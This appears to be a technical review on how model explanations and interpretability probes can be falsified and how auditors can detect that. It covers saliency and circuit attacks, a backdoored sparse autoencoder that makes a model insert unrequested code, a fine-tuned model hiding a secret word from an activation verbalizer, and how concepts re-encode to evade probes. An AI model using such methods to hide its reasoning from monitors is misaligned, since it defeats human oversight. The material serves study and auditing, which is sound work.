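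The synthetic images hardly changed. One channel's still suggested cats when most of its top dataset images were goldfish. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) used an attack called ProxPulse to change both kinds of picture together. ProxPulse raises a channel's response to a target image and to everything within a small distance of it, so that both the search for top dataset images and the generation of synthetic ones lead to that region.

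The table shows the results for AlexNet, whose original accuracy was 56.5%. The last column gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a channel's responses to a large set of images before and after the attack. The share of image pairs that stay in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.53 means that about 77% of pairs do, compared with 50% for a random order.

| Attack | Layer | Accuracy afterward | Rank correlation |
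|---|---|---|---|
| Push-down | 5 | 56.2% | 0.53 |
| Push-up | 5 | 56.3% | 0.65 |
| ProxPulse | 5 | 56.0% | 0.75 |
| Push-down | 4 | 56.2% | 0.55 |
| ProxPulse | 4 | 55.7% | −0.28 |

Accuracy barely fell, but the channels did not fully keep their roles. For ProxPulse on layer 4, most image pairs changed order. The correlation was even lower in an early layer of a ResNet-50, at −0.38. Nanfack and colleagues acknowledge that the layer 4 channels probably behave differently after training. Their preservation term covers only the network's final outputs, so training could change what individual channels do.

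In one sense, top dataset images also can't be false. If goldfish excite a channel most, a page of goldfish correctly shows this. It misleads only people who conclude that the channel mainly detects goldfish, when its responses to most other images are still in largely the same order as before.

A test on gender bias comes closer to the lazy developer's goal. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues took 200 AlexNet neurons related to people and trained them to respond similarly to men and women. The top images became more balanced, and accuracy went from 56.45% to 56.56%. But the gap between how often the network recognized male and female baseball players only fell from 77 to 73 percentage points, perhaps because other neurons in the layer still carried the difference.

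ProxPulse did badly when Bareeva and colleagues tried it on their wolf spider neuron. Accuracy fell to 69.0%, and the synthetic image was no more similar to the Dalmatian than before. However, they were comparing it with their own method, and they tested it on a single output neuron, while its inventors had tested it on whole hidden layers.

### Changing a circuit

To find a circuit, Nanfack and colleagues score each kernel (a small grid of weights connecting two channels) by the average of |w × ∂f/∂w| over its weights w, where f is the channel they want to explain. They keep the highest-scoring kernels and delete the rest.

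ProxPulse left these circuits mostly intact. In the example examined, at least half of the channels shown in each earlier layer remained. Keeping only 30% of the parameters even restored the channel's original synthetic image.

They then designed CircuitBreaker, which attacks the scores directly by penalizing the network whenever a kernel that used to rank near the top scores higher than one that didn't. It also uses the ProxPulse term to preserve the explained channel's picture. They applied it separately to ten channels in each of three AlexNet layers. Accuracy stayed near 56.5%, but the new scores in earlier layers correlated only weakly with the old ones. Changing several circuits at once without losing accuracy was harder.

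This may not be decoupling. The new circuits reproduced the channel's responses to real images about as well as the old ones, at least when they kept more than half of the parameters. Training may have moved the computation to other kernels, in which case the new diagram is accurate. Deleting the formerly top-ranked kernels from the retrained network would help settle this. If the channel then stopped working, the network must still depend on those kernels, and the new scores would be wrong.

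### Features with labels in words

Many researchers think that single neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts, so they look for more meaningful directions in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. From an activation h, it computes

z = φ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where φ sets most entries to zero. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of z active. Each entry of z is called a feature, and software labels it by summarizing the texts that activate it. These labels resemble top dataset images, so retraining the model could presumably make them misleading in the same way. However, several recent attacks change the input or the autoencoder and leave the model alone.

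Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed or added one token in a prompt. In their main experiment, only 20% to 30% of the original active features remained among the most active ones. Probes on the model's own activations still identified the prompt's topic nearly as often as before. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing one word with a synonym could also change most of GPT-2's top 20 features. These replacements changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time, so part of the change in features came from the model itself. Both studies found that small changes to the input can change which features are most active. They don't show that training can falsify features, or estimate the cost of doing so.

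In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) retrained only the autoencoder's decoder (W₂ and b₂). A given activation therefore produces the same features as before but a different reconstruction, ĥ. When someone inserts this autoencoder into the model, ĥ replaces the original activation and makes the model add unrequested code to its programs. The features no longer have the effects that their labels suggest, but the cause is the altered autoencoder rather than the model.

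The forum post *Can You Hide From a Natural Language Autoencoder?* describes a small experiment that did retrain a model. It tested an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The experiment first optimized individual activations to reverse the verbalizer's description of whether the model was seeking wealth. Wrong descriptions rose from 26.5% to 81.4%, while 99.6% of the model's answers stayed the same. This result has the same limitation as Jain and Wallace's attention weights, because no trained model had produced the activations.

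The author then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The verbalizer named the word about 60% of the time when it was "cloud" and about 40% of the time for three other words. When training also penalized layer 20 activations for differing from the original model's, the verbalizer named the word much less often, but the model got worse at the game. It scored about 75% for keeping to the trained behavior in the better runs, compared with 88% to 100% without the penalty.

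Some of the apparent concealment may therefore be a failure to learn the game. The description of layer 20 may also have been correct, since the penalty kept that layer close to a model that had never learned the word. The later layers, which this verbalizer did not read, could have stored the word instead.

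## Which explanations are harder to falsify, and what can an auditor check?

Explanations that average gradients over many points are sometimes much harder to falsify than a plain gradient, but each has failed in at least one experiment. Projection onto the data surface is the only newer defense that researchers have directly attacked, and it held up well on small images. An auditor can often learn more by changing realistic inputs and comparing the outputs than by asking for a better explanation.

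### Averaging gradients over many points

SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of an input and averages their gradients. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the input x:

importance of entry j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × (average of ∂s/∂xⱼ along the path)

Averaging removes slopes that are steep only over tiny distances. Suppose a developer adds 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a score. The added term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its slope can reach 10. Between x = 0 and x = 1, that slope swings between 10 and −10 many times and averages less than 0.01.

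Heo and colleagues tried to falsify SmoothGrad by retraining VGG19 to move its gradient maps to the border of the image. The SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false only after the network had lost about 10% of its top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the correct class is among the five with the highest scores. Their other manipulations reduced this accuracy by only about 1%. However, they tested one network and judged the maps by eye. They also penalized the plain gradient instead of the averaged one that SmoothGrad uses, so a direct attack might have reduced accuracy less.

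SmoothGrad gave almost no protection against the facade that Wang and colleagues attached to BERT, although they had trained the facade only on plain gradients. The facade's gradients are presumably large throughout the area that the noise covers, so averaging doesn't remove them. Integrated gradients was far more resistant. The table shows how often the first token received the most importance.

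| Task and method | Original BERT | With facade | With facade and BERT's own gradients suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Sentiment, integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| Inference, SmoothGrad | 1.1% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Inference, integrated gradients | 0.3% | 2.5% | 5.6% |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT to minimize

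3 × task loss + Σᵢ |∇ᵢL · xᵢ|

The sum penalizes large gradients at every token, so that BERT's gradients interfere less with the facade's. The merged model was only slightly less accurate than the original BERT, scoring 92.4% for sentiment (0.3 points lower) and 90.3% for inference (0.4 points lower).

Without this step, the stop-word facade also failed to hide gender from integrated gradients in the occupation task. The importance of pronouns rose from 43% to 54% above that of an average token.

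A property called completeness probably explains the resistance of integrated gradients better than the reason Wang and colleagues give. Completeness means that the importances always add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. If the facade's output hardly varies along the path, its contributions must add up to almost nothing, while BERT's add up to a real difference in score. Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance to the fact that two models with equal outputs on every input must have equal integrated gradients. But such models must also have equal plain gradients, so this can't explain why one method failed and the other didn't.

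Completeness constrains only the sum of the contributions, though, so large ones can cancel. The bank in the loan example hid its use of gender by adding 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. For a woman with an income of 0.5 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives −0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for taxes. These add up to −0.85, her correct score, but gender accounts for only 0.2% of the sum of their absolute values. SmoothGrad doesn't help either, because the added term has the same slopes everywhere.

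Cancellation may be how Anders and colleagues misled integrated gradients in image networks. The attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points. They retrained the network's parameters, so no unmodified network remained to contribute its usual importance scores. An image also has many more pixels than a sentence has tokens, so more contributions can cancel. Targeting integrated gradients may have helped but was probably not essential, because they also report that a single network misled three gradient methods at once. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

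### A method can resist attack and still be uninformative

The property that makes integrated gradients harder to falsify also limits what people can learn from it. For example, suppose a model has one feature, x, and its score is 10x(1 − x). The score is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, the feature's importance at x = 1 is zero. A model that ignores the feature would get the same importance, even though the first model's score has a slope of −10 at that point.

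*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's importance depends only on its own function. For any importance a feature could be assigned, and any way the output could respond to small changes in that feature, some model has both, provided that the baseline is far enough from the input and the class of models is rich enough, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

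Anyone who uses only the importance to judge whether a model depends on a feature therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance of finding none when none exists. Both are worst-case values over all models in the class. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten unmanipulated networks on each of eight datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was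 rather harsh because it treated each pixel as a feature, while people usually look at whole regions of an attribution map.

### Keeping only the slopes along the data

Anders and colleagues based a defense on their own theorem. Two classifiers that agree on all real data can differ only in the slopes that lead off the data surface, so the defense deletes those slopes. Let h be the gradient, and let q₁ to q_d be perpendicular directions of length one along the surface near the input. Then

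projected map = Σᵢ (qᵢ · h) qᵢ

In the loan example, the surface contains the gender direction (1, 0, 0) and the direction (0, 1, 0.4), in which income and taxes rise together. Projecting the bank's original gradient (0.9, 0.1, 0) gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Because 400.1 − 0.4 × 1000 = 0.1, projecting the manipulated gradient (0.9, 400.1, −1000) gives exactly the same result, which brings gender's share back to 88%.

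The projection also removes some accurate information about the model. If the bank used 0.25 × taxes instead of 0.1 × income, every real applicant's score would stay the same and so would the projected map, so a regulator couldn't tell which one the model used. That is harmless here, but it would matter if a permitted feature always matched a protected one.

Finding the surface is the most demanding step. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through each image and its nearest neighbors in the training data. This didn't work for CIFAR10, where an image's nearest neighbors often show something quite different. Instead, they trained an autoencoder for each class to compress an image to a short code and reconstruct it. They then used the directions in which small changes to the code alter the reconstruction most. This took about 48 hours on four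 graphics cards. They describe the task for ImageNet as resource-intensive and challenging.

They then attacked the defense directly by putting the projected map into the loss and training networks to make the map show the number 42. On FashionMNIST, the projected maps resembled the target much less than ordinary maps did after the same kind of attack, even when they raised the weight of the signal term from 4 to 9. If the surface were known perfectly, such an attack could not succeed without changing the predictions. Because the surface is only estimated, some slopes that lead off the real one remain after the projection, and a developer can still change them. The guarantee is also weaker for integrated gradients, because most points on the path from a black image to a photograph don't look like real data.

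Training a network to resist altered inputs brings its gradients closer to the data surface, but does not by itself prevent someone from falsifying its explanations. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 this way and continued the training while they falsified its Grad-CAM maps. The highlighted regions moved to the image border, and the network kept its accuracy on both ordinary and altered images.

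### Two defenses from 2025

DiffGradCAM, proposed by Piland and colleagues, changes the score that Grad-CAM explains. It replaces the score of class c with

sᶜ − (average score of all the other classes)

This closes the softmax loophole, because any term added equally to every class score cancels out. On four unmanipulated ImageNet networks, the new maps were nearly identical to Grad-CAM's.

Piland and colleagues also measured how much each type of map changed on 5,000 images after they retrained the networks to falsify Grad-CAM. The table gives the mean squared change for maps scaled between 0 and 1. Grad-CAM++ is an older variant that weights each position in a feature map separately.

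| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++ | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

DiffGradCAM changed much less than Grad-CAM on three networks and slightly more on ConvNeXt. But Grad-CAM++ changed about as little on those three without using score differences, and adding score differences improved it only slightly. A small change also doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a method that drew the same map for every network would show no change at all.

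Piland and colleagues report no attack on DiffGradCAM. However, a developer who expected an auditor to use it could include its maps in the training loss. The softmax loophole would no longer help the developer, but slopes off the data surface can change the difference between two scores as easily as they change a single score.

Chauhan and colleagues created SHLIME by multiplying the LIME and SHAP values for each feature. They tested it on the COMPAS data against the models that hide their reliance on race by detecting altered inputs. SHLIME identified the bias in over 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75. Beyond that point it got worse gradually, whereas LIME alone fails abruptly.

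If an attack reduces LIME's value for race to zero, the product of the LIME and SHAP values is also zero, whatever the SHAP value is. The decoy feature would also get a low product if its SHAP value were zero, so the ranking could depend on small leftover values. Showing an auditor both explanations would avoid this problem. Chauhan and colleagues used detectors built for LIME or SHAP alone, and acknowledge that they can't compare the methods fairly without a detector built for the combination.

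### What an auditor can check with queries alone

An auditor who can only submit inputs and see predictions can swap one realistic input for another. In the loan example, changing only an applicant's gender reverses the bank's decision, no matter how the developer has altered the map. The swap doesn't expose reliance on a substitute for gender, such as a first name, unless the auditor swaps that too. It also misses behavior that depends on something absent from the test inputs, like the smiley sticker that triggered a false heat map in one experiment.

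Testing many small changes is more thorough. Bilodeau and colleagues considered a feature that can change by up to δ, and a model whose output either ignores this or changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. If L is the steepest slope the model can have, then n random queries detect the dependence with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. With slopes up to 100 times steeper, which a manipulated model might well have, it takes about 575 queries to reach 90%. The number also grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate about 20,000 queries for ten pixels with L = 1, and at that rate 20 pixels would take about 200 million. The small changes can also make an input look artificial, and a model that detects artificial inputs can then behave well for the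 auditor.

If the developer supplies a saliency map, the auditor can remove the parts of the input it marks as important and see whether the model's score falls. Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator couldn't discover the lazy developer's bias without the original model or the training data. But in their own removal test, removing the parts marked by the false map lowered the score less than removing random parts, which an auditor could notice without seeing the original model. This test can detect a map that points to irrelevant regions, but not one that marks some important regions and omits one the developer wants to hide. The test also uses damaged images, which a model could learn to detect.

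*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* proposes a check, AXE, that does not alter inputs. If an explanation ranks race first, AXE predicts the model's output for each person from the outputs for other real people who are most similar in race, ignoring all other features. For the COMPAS model built to deceive LIME, these predictions were correct for 99% of people when AXE used race and 74% when it used the decoy feature. AXE rated the right feature higher for all ten manipulated models in the study. Two checks that alter inputs rated the wrong feature higher, one for three of the ten models and the other for seven.

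The attack was bound to fail against AXE because it changed the models' behavior only on artificial inputs. The test was also easy because each biased model used only one feature. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model relies on it, so a harmless feature that closely tracks race could score as well as race itself. A developer who knew about AXE could look for such a feature and present it as the explanation.

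Auditors can also collect many predictions and explanations and look for contradictions between them. Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, proved that this can take an enormous number of queries when inputs have many features. The smaller the region each explanation covers, the more queries the auditor needs. If an explanation covers a tenth of the range of each of ten features, and the data are evenly spread, only one input in ten billion falls in its region, so the auditor will probably never see a second input that could contradict it.

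In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), correct explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst cases still required many. The paper leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so this reduction may disappear when the developer is dishonest.

Some developers explain a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. An auditor can compare how accurately the imitation matches the real model for different groups of people. A large gap is suspicious, but every imperfect imitation has some gap. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* reports that no check can rule out such deception in general.

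### What access to the weights adds

An auditor who has the weights can compute explanations instead of relying on the developer's. Wang and colleagues recommend using methods that are as different as possible. Their facade changes gradients, but they expect it not to affect LIME and SHAP, so an auditor who compared either one with a gradient-based explanation would probably notice a disagreement. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, because Dimanov and colleagues used one penalty to lower a sensitive feature in the rankings of six methods.

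The auditor can also delete suspicious parts of the network. If the auditor deleted the facade from the merged BERT, the model would make nearly the same predictions, but its saliency maps would look completely different. The same test would expose the extra feature map that Viering and colleagues added to falsify Grad-CAM. The auditor has to find the added part first, which is harder if the developer has shuffled the weights, and the test doesn't work on a retrained network because it has no separate part to delete.

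Changing the activations directly, as Karvonen and Marks did with hiring models, is a better test of what a model relies on. If neutralizing the gender direction changes the decisions, the model is almost certainly not ignoring gender, regardless of what its maps look like. If the decisions don't change, the auditor may have missed another place where the model encodes gender. Large changes to the activations can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to gender, so the auditor should compare the result with the effect of equally large changes in random directions.

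An auditor learns little by adding random noise to a model's weights. When Heo and colleagues did this to an original ResNet50 and a manipulated one, the accuracy of both fell in much the same way, and the false maps largely survived. Fine-tuning might remove a manipulation, but Wang and colleagues point out that it also changes the model. If the explanation changes afterward, the auditor can't tell whether fine-tuning removed a manipulation or gave the model a new explanation because the model itself had changed.

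### What training data and earlier checkpoints add

An auditor with the training data can estimate the data surface and project the maps onto it. The auditor can also find relationships in the data, such as the fixed tax rate, that indicate where large contributions might cancel. These checks expose manipulations of the model's behavior off the surface. They don't help if the developer has changed how the model treats real people while keeping its overall accuracy, because the projected map then correctly describes the changed model.

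An auditor with the training data can also train a new model with the ordinary task loss and compare its explanation maps with those of the developer's model. But two honestly trained models can rely on different features, so a difference between the maps is only weak evidence that the developer manipulated them.

An earlier checkpoint of the same model is a closer comparison. If the predictions have hardly changed but the maps now highlight irrelevant parts of the input, the auditor has good reason to suspect decoupling. To measure how much maps change in ordinary training, the auditor can train a copy of the checkpoint for the same number of steps without the signal term. Swapping or removing inputs in both versions then helps distinguish a false map from a real repair. For a probe, the closest equivalent is to refit it on the new activations.

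This comparison catches only manipulation after the developer saved the checkpoint. A developer who included the signal in the loss from the first training step has no clean checkpoint to provide, and a developer willing to falsify a map might also supply a false checkpoint.

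## Where does the information go when a model is trained against a probe?

Training against a probe can move a concept to a new direction in the activations, erase it from the layer, or leave it in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. The original probe can fail in all three cases, so researchers need other probes to tell which one occurred.

### A fresh classifier succeeds where the adversary failed

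Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks on tweets. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier used the vector for a task. A second classifier, called the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector. The adversary minimized its own loss, while the encoder and the task classifier minimized

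task loss − adversary's loss

This rewards vectors from which the adversary can't predict the attribute. In this report's terms, the adversary is a continuously updated nonlinear probe.

One task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, which the researchers had inferred from its emojis before deleting them. The other was to tell whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Both groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

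The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the encoder and used its vectors to train a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. The table compares encoders trained with and without an adversary.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy without | Task accuracy with | Fresh classifier without | Fresh classifier with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
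| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Training against the adversary removed some information and lowered task accuracy by up to 2.7 points, but it removed far less than the adversary's own score suggested. This is probably because the adversary had to learn from an encoder that changed at every step, while the fresh classifier learned from fixed vectors.

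Stronger adversaries didn't solve the problem. With five adversaries, the fresh classifier still predicted race from the sentiment vectors 54.8% of the time, and sentiment accuracy fell to 63.8%. With ten, the network couldn't learn the task at all. Removing race lowered sentiment accuracy more when race was useful for the task. In a version of the data where race and sentiment were correlated, five adversaries reduced sentiment accuracy from 79.5% to 71.5% and the fresh classifier's accuracy from 73.5% to 58.6%.

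Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned part of this result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They trained fresh classifiers on the original tweets and tested them on other people's writing. For gender, accuracy was 53.7% on new authors from the same collection and between 48% and 50% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. For age, it was 53.5% on new authors, 55.1% on blogs and close to 50% elsewhere. Most of the gender and age information that the fresh classifiers had found was therefore specific to one sample of tweets. The same was largely true of encoders trained without an adversary.

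Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, but Elazar and Goldberg had already tried their race classifier on 166,000 new tweets from the same source. It was 59.7% accurate, so the race result is better supported. Neither study tested whether the task classifier relied on the attribute.

### Three outcomes and five levels of monitoring

A fresh classifier can show that information survived, but not what form it took or why the old probe missed it. Fel and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied this in November 2026 and found three outcomes:

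- **Re-encoding.** The concept moves to a new direction. The old probe fails, but a new linear probe at the same layer works.
- **Erasure.** The layer stops encoding the concept, so every probe at that layer fails.
- **Nonlinear encoding.** The concept survives in a combination of features. Linear probes fail, but a nonlinear one works.

To distinguish these outcomes, they propose five levels of monitoring, each of which lets the researcher change more of the original probe.

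| Level | Monitor | What it means if only this level and later ones work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old probe, unchanged | The concept is still readable in the old way |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The linear encoding has changed |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The encoding has become nonlinear |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the model |
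| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The text or image reveals the concept, but the trained model may not encode it |

In language models, level 2 has usually been enough so far. For example, Libon and colleagues found that a linear probe refitted after training separated harmful from harmless text about as well as a probe did in the original model.

### What a linear probe cannot see

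Linear erasure removes a concept from activations with a formula instead of an adversary. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a version called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses from every activation, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats. One round usually isn't enough because several directions can carry parts of the information.

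*LEACE* (2023) introduced a one-step method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. It is based on a theorem that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. The usual training losses are convex, so a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on the class's average activation. If the averages are all equal, the probe gives the same output for each, so its loss can't be lower than that of a constant guess.

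For a concept with two classes, let μ be the average activation, δ the difference between the two class averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ is invertible, let q = Σ⁻¹δ. LEACE replaces each activation h with

h − [q·(h − μ) / (q·δ)] δ

The vector q is the direction a least-squares probe would use to detect the concept, and δ is the direction in which the average activation moves when the concept changes. The formula uses q to estimate how much of the concept h contains, then subtracts that amount along δ, which makes the class averages equal. Among all linear edits that do this, with or without an added constant, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

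The guarantee covers only linear probes, and a small example shows what they can miss. Let a be +1 or −1 at random, let the concept c be +1 or −1, and let b = a × c. The activation consists of a and b. There are four equally likely cases:

| c | a | b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Both a and b average zero whichever value c has, so the class averages are already equal and LEACE would leave the activation unchanged. Any linear score w₁a + w₂b has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With a well-chosen cutoff, such a score could still classify three of the four cases correctly, but ordinary training would produce a probe with a constant output. The product of a and b, however, always equals c, because a × b = a × a × c = c.

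Two ReLU neurons in the next layer can turn this back into a linear encoding:

c = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

If a and b are equal, one of the two neurons outputs 2 and the result is +1. If they differ, both output 0 and the result is −1.

A network doesn't need to be trained against a probe to contain such a code. When a and c are both +1 or −1,

ReLU(a + c) = (1 + a + c + ac) / 2

Linear erasure deletes the c term but leaves the ac term, which is b in the example. Fel and colleagues found this effect in a small, untrained network. After linear erasure, a linear probe could no longer detect the concept, but a nonlinear probe explained 94% to 95% of its variance. Training can strengthen this nonlinear code and lead later layers to use it.

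### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds experiment with landbirds and waterbirds, described earlier, shows the outcomes in a real image network, DINOv2. Fel and colleagues trained the network on 2,066 birds, each on the background that matched its class, and tested it on 256 others. They estimated the background direction v from 64 birds shown on both backgrounds, by subtracting the average land activation from the average water activation. They recomputed v every 100 steps during training.

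They tried seven penalties on how strongly the class score s depends on v. Three of them penalize the square of one of these quantities:

- **Gradient:** v·∇s, the slope of the score along v.
- **Gradient × Input:** (v·∇s)(v·h), the same slope times the activation's own value along v.
- **Shuffle:** the change in the score when the value along v is replaced by another image's.

At the network's last layer, every penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, as reported earlier. Gradient and two penalties that use random noise, SmoothGrad and Noise, kept the old background probe's AUROC near 1.0. The most accurate penalties lowered it to about 0.5, and a new nonlinear probe also failed, which suggests that these penalties erased the background information.

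The formulas help explain the difference. Training can lower the Gradient penalty by making the score insensitive to v, which leaves the background readable. The Gradient × Input penalty multiplies that sensitivity by v·h, the background's value in the activation, so training can also lower it by shrinking v·h. Fel and colleagues tested this by weakening the training signal that reached v·h. The old probe kept working until the signal passed a critical strength, then abruptly failed. A larger penalty weight lowered that critical strength. A developer who wants to keep the probe can therefore block this part of the training signal.

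"Erasure" may be too strong, though. In another set of runs with Gradient × Input, the AUROC of new linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, still far better than guessing. In a ResNet-50 trained with the same penalty, the background stayed linearly readable.

Accuracy rose whether or not the old probe survived, so a failed probe is not proof of evasion.

Accuracy also depended on which direction was penalized. When only the layers after the activation could change, penalizing the difference of averages gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalizing a trained probe's direction gave about 80%. Training a probe finds the direction that best detects the background, like q in the LEACE formula. To make the score independent of the background, the penalty has to act on the direction in which the activation moves when the background changes, like δ.

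A single direction may also miss part of a concept. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain. Its accuracy on the worst group was 33.3%, versus 56.0% when trained on balanced data. Penalizing several directions at once sometimes did better than training on balanced data, and eight directions worked better than one. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

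### Linear erasure in the middle of a network

At layer 9 of DINOv2, all the penalties kept the old probe's AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% for Gradient × Input to 93.8% for Shuffle. After linear erasure with LEACE at the same layer, the old probe scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers.

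LEACE had made the average activation the same for land and water, but the activations still varied around that average in different ways. Similarly, a and b in the example both average zero for either value of c, but they always agree when c = +1 and always disagree when c = −1. The next layers of DINOv2 could turn the remaining difference between land and water back into a linear encoding. An auditor who used only linear probes at layer 9 would have concluded that the information about the background was gone.

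The two linear scores are not exactly 0.5, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average in both classes and still be informative by AUROC, which depends only on ranking. Suppose a score is 3 for a quarter of the positive examples, −1 for the other positive examples, and 0 for every negative example. Both classes average zero, yet the AUROC is 0.25.

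Erasure can also work less well on new data. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026), probes still reached 58.5% to 59.8% accuracy on held-out images after LEACE erasure. One type of linear probe reached 83% to 96% on erased features when both the erasure and the probe used single-precision arithmetic, but about 51% when both used double precision. A weaker probe reached only about 51% on the single-precision features, so an auditor relying on it would have missed the information left by rounding errors.

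### How quickly a concept returns

When Fel and colleagues kept the penalty on the original background direction, the network re-encoded the background along a new one. They use a linear model to explain how fast this happened.

Suppose the input contains some useful features and one unwanted feature u, which is independent of the others and has variance one. An encoder computes an activation, a projection P deletes the direction that represents u, and a linear head with weights w makes the prediction. Let β be the weight on u in the best linear predictor.

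Before the deletion, the model has learned to use u correctly, so its errors are uncorrelated with u. Right after the deletion, the prediction lacks the term βu, and the errors are correlated with u again. For a squared loss, gradient descent then adds u back to the activation at the rate

β × Pw

Here Pw is the part of the head's weights that the deletion left intact. It isn't small, because the head uses it to read the useful features. The model's effective weight on u therefore starts to grow at the rate

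β × ‖Pw‖²

The old encoding of u doesn't appear in this formula, so even deleting it completely doesn't delay the new encoding. For example, if ‖Pw‖² = 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and the head stays fixed, each step closes 1% of the remaining gap. The model regains about 10% of its old reliance on u after 10 steps, 40% after 50 and 99% after 500.

A penalty on a fixed direction has the same weakness, since it doesn't act on the new encoding. The researcher has to recompute the direction before much of the concept has returned. In the Waterbirds experiment with Gradient × Input, recomputing it every 50 steps was frequent enough, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. With 5,000 steps between updates, the network's dependence on the background returned each time. The right interval depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would still help with the task. Each update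 also removes the new encoding, which raises the task loss and leads the network to encode the concept again.

*A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* reports a related result for a fixed erasure layer. Fine-tuning one block before that layer brought accuracy on the target to 91.7% in ten steps, and a network without the erasure learned no faster.

If other features are strongly correlated with u, stopping training early can help. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 and all parts of the linear model learn at the same rate. The model first compensates for the deletion of u partly by relying on the correlated features, then later shifts back to u. At the best stopping point, 2.1% of the extra loss caused by the deletion remains, and reliance on u is at 53% of its original level. If the other features were uncorrelated with u, reliance would be back at 86% by the time the loss had recovered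 as much.

### When the direction is updated too often

Updating the probe frequently stops a feature from returning along a new direction, but it can push the network to encode the feature nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues showed this in a small residual network, where each block adds its output to a shared activation. They repeatedly found the unwanted feature's current direction and deleted it.

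When updates were 20 or more steps apart, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time. That encoding lay along Pw, the direction the head also used for useful features, so the next deletion removed some of the useful features too. Accuracy right after a new deletion was about 50%, although a model without the unwanted feature could reach 65.2%.

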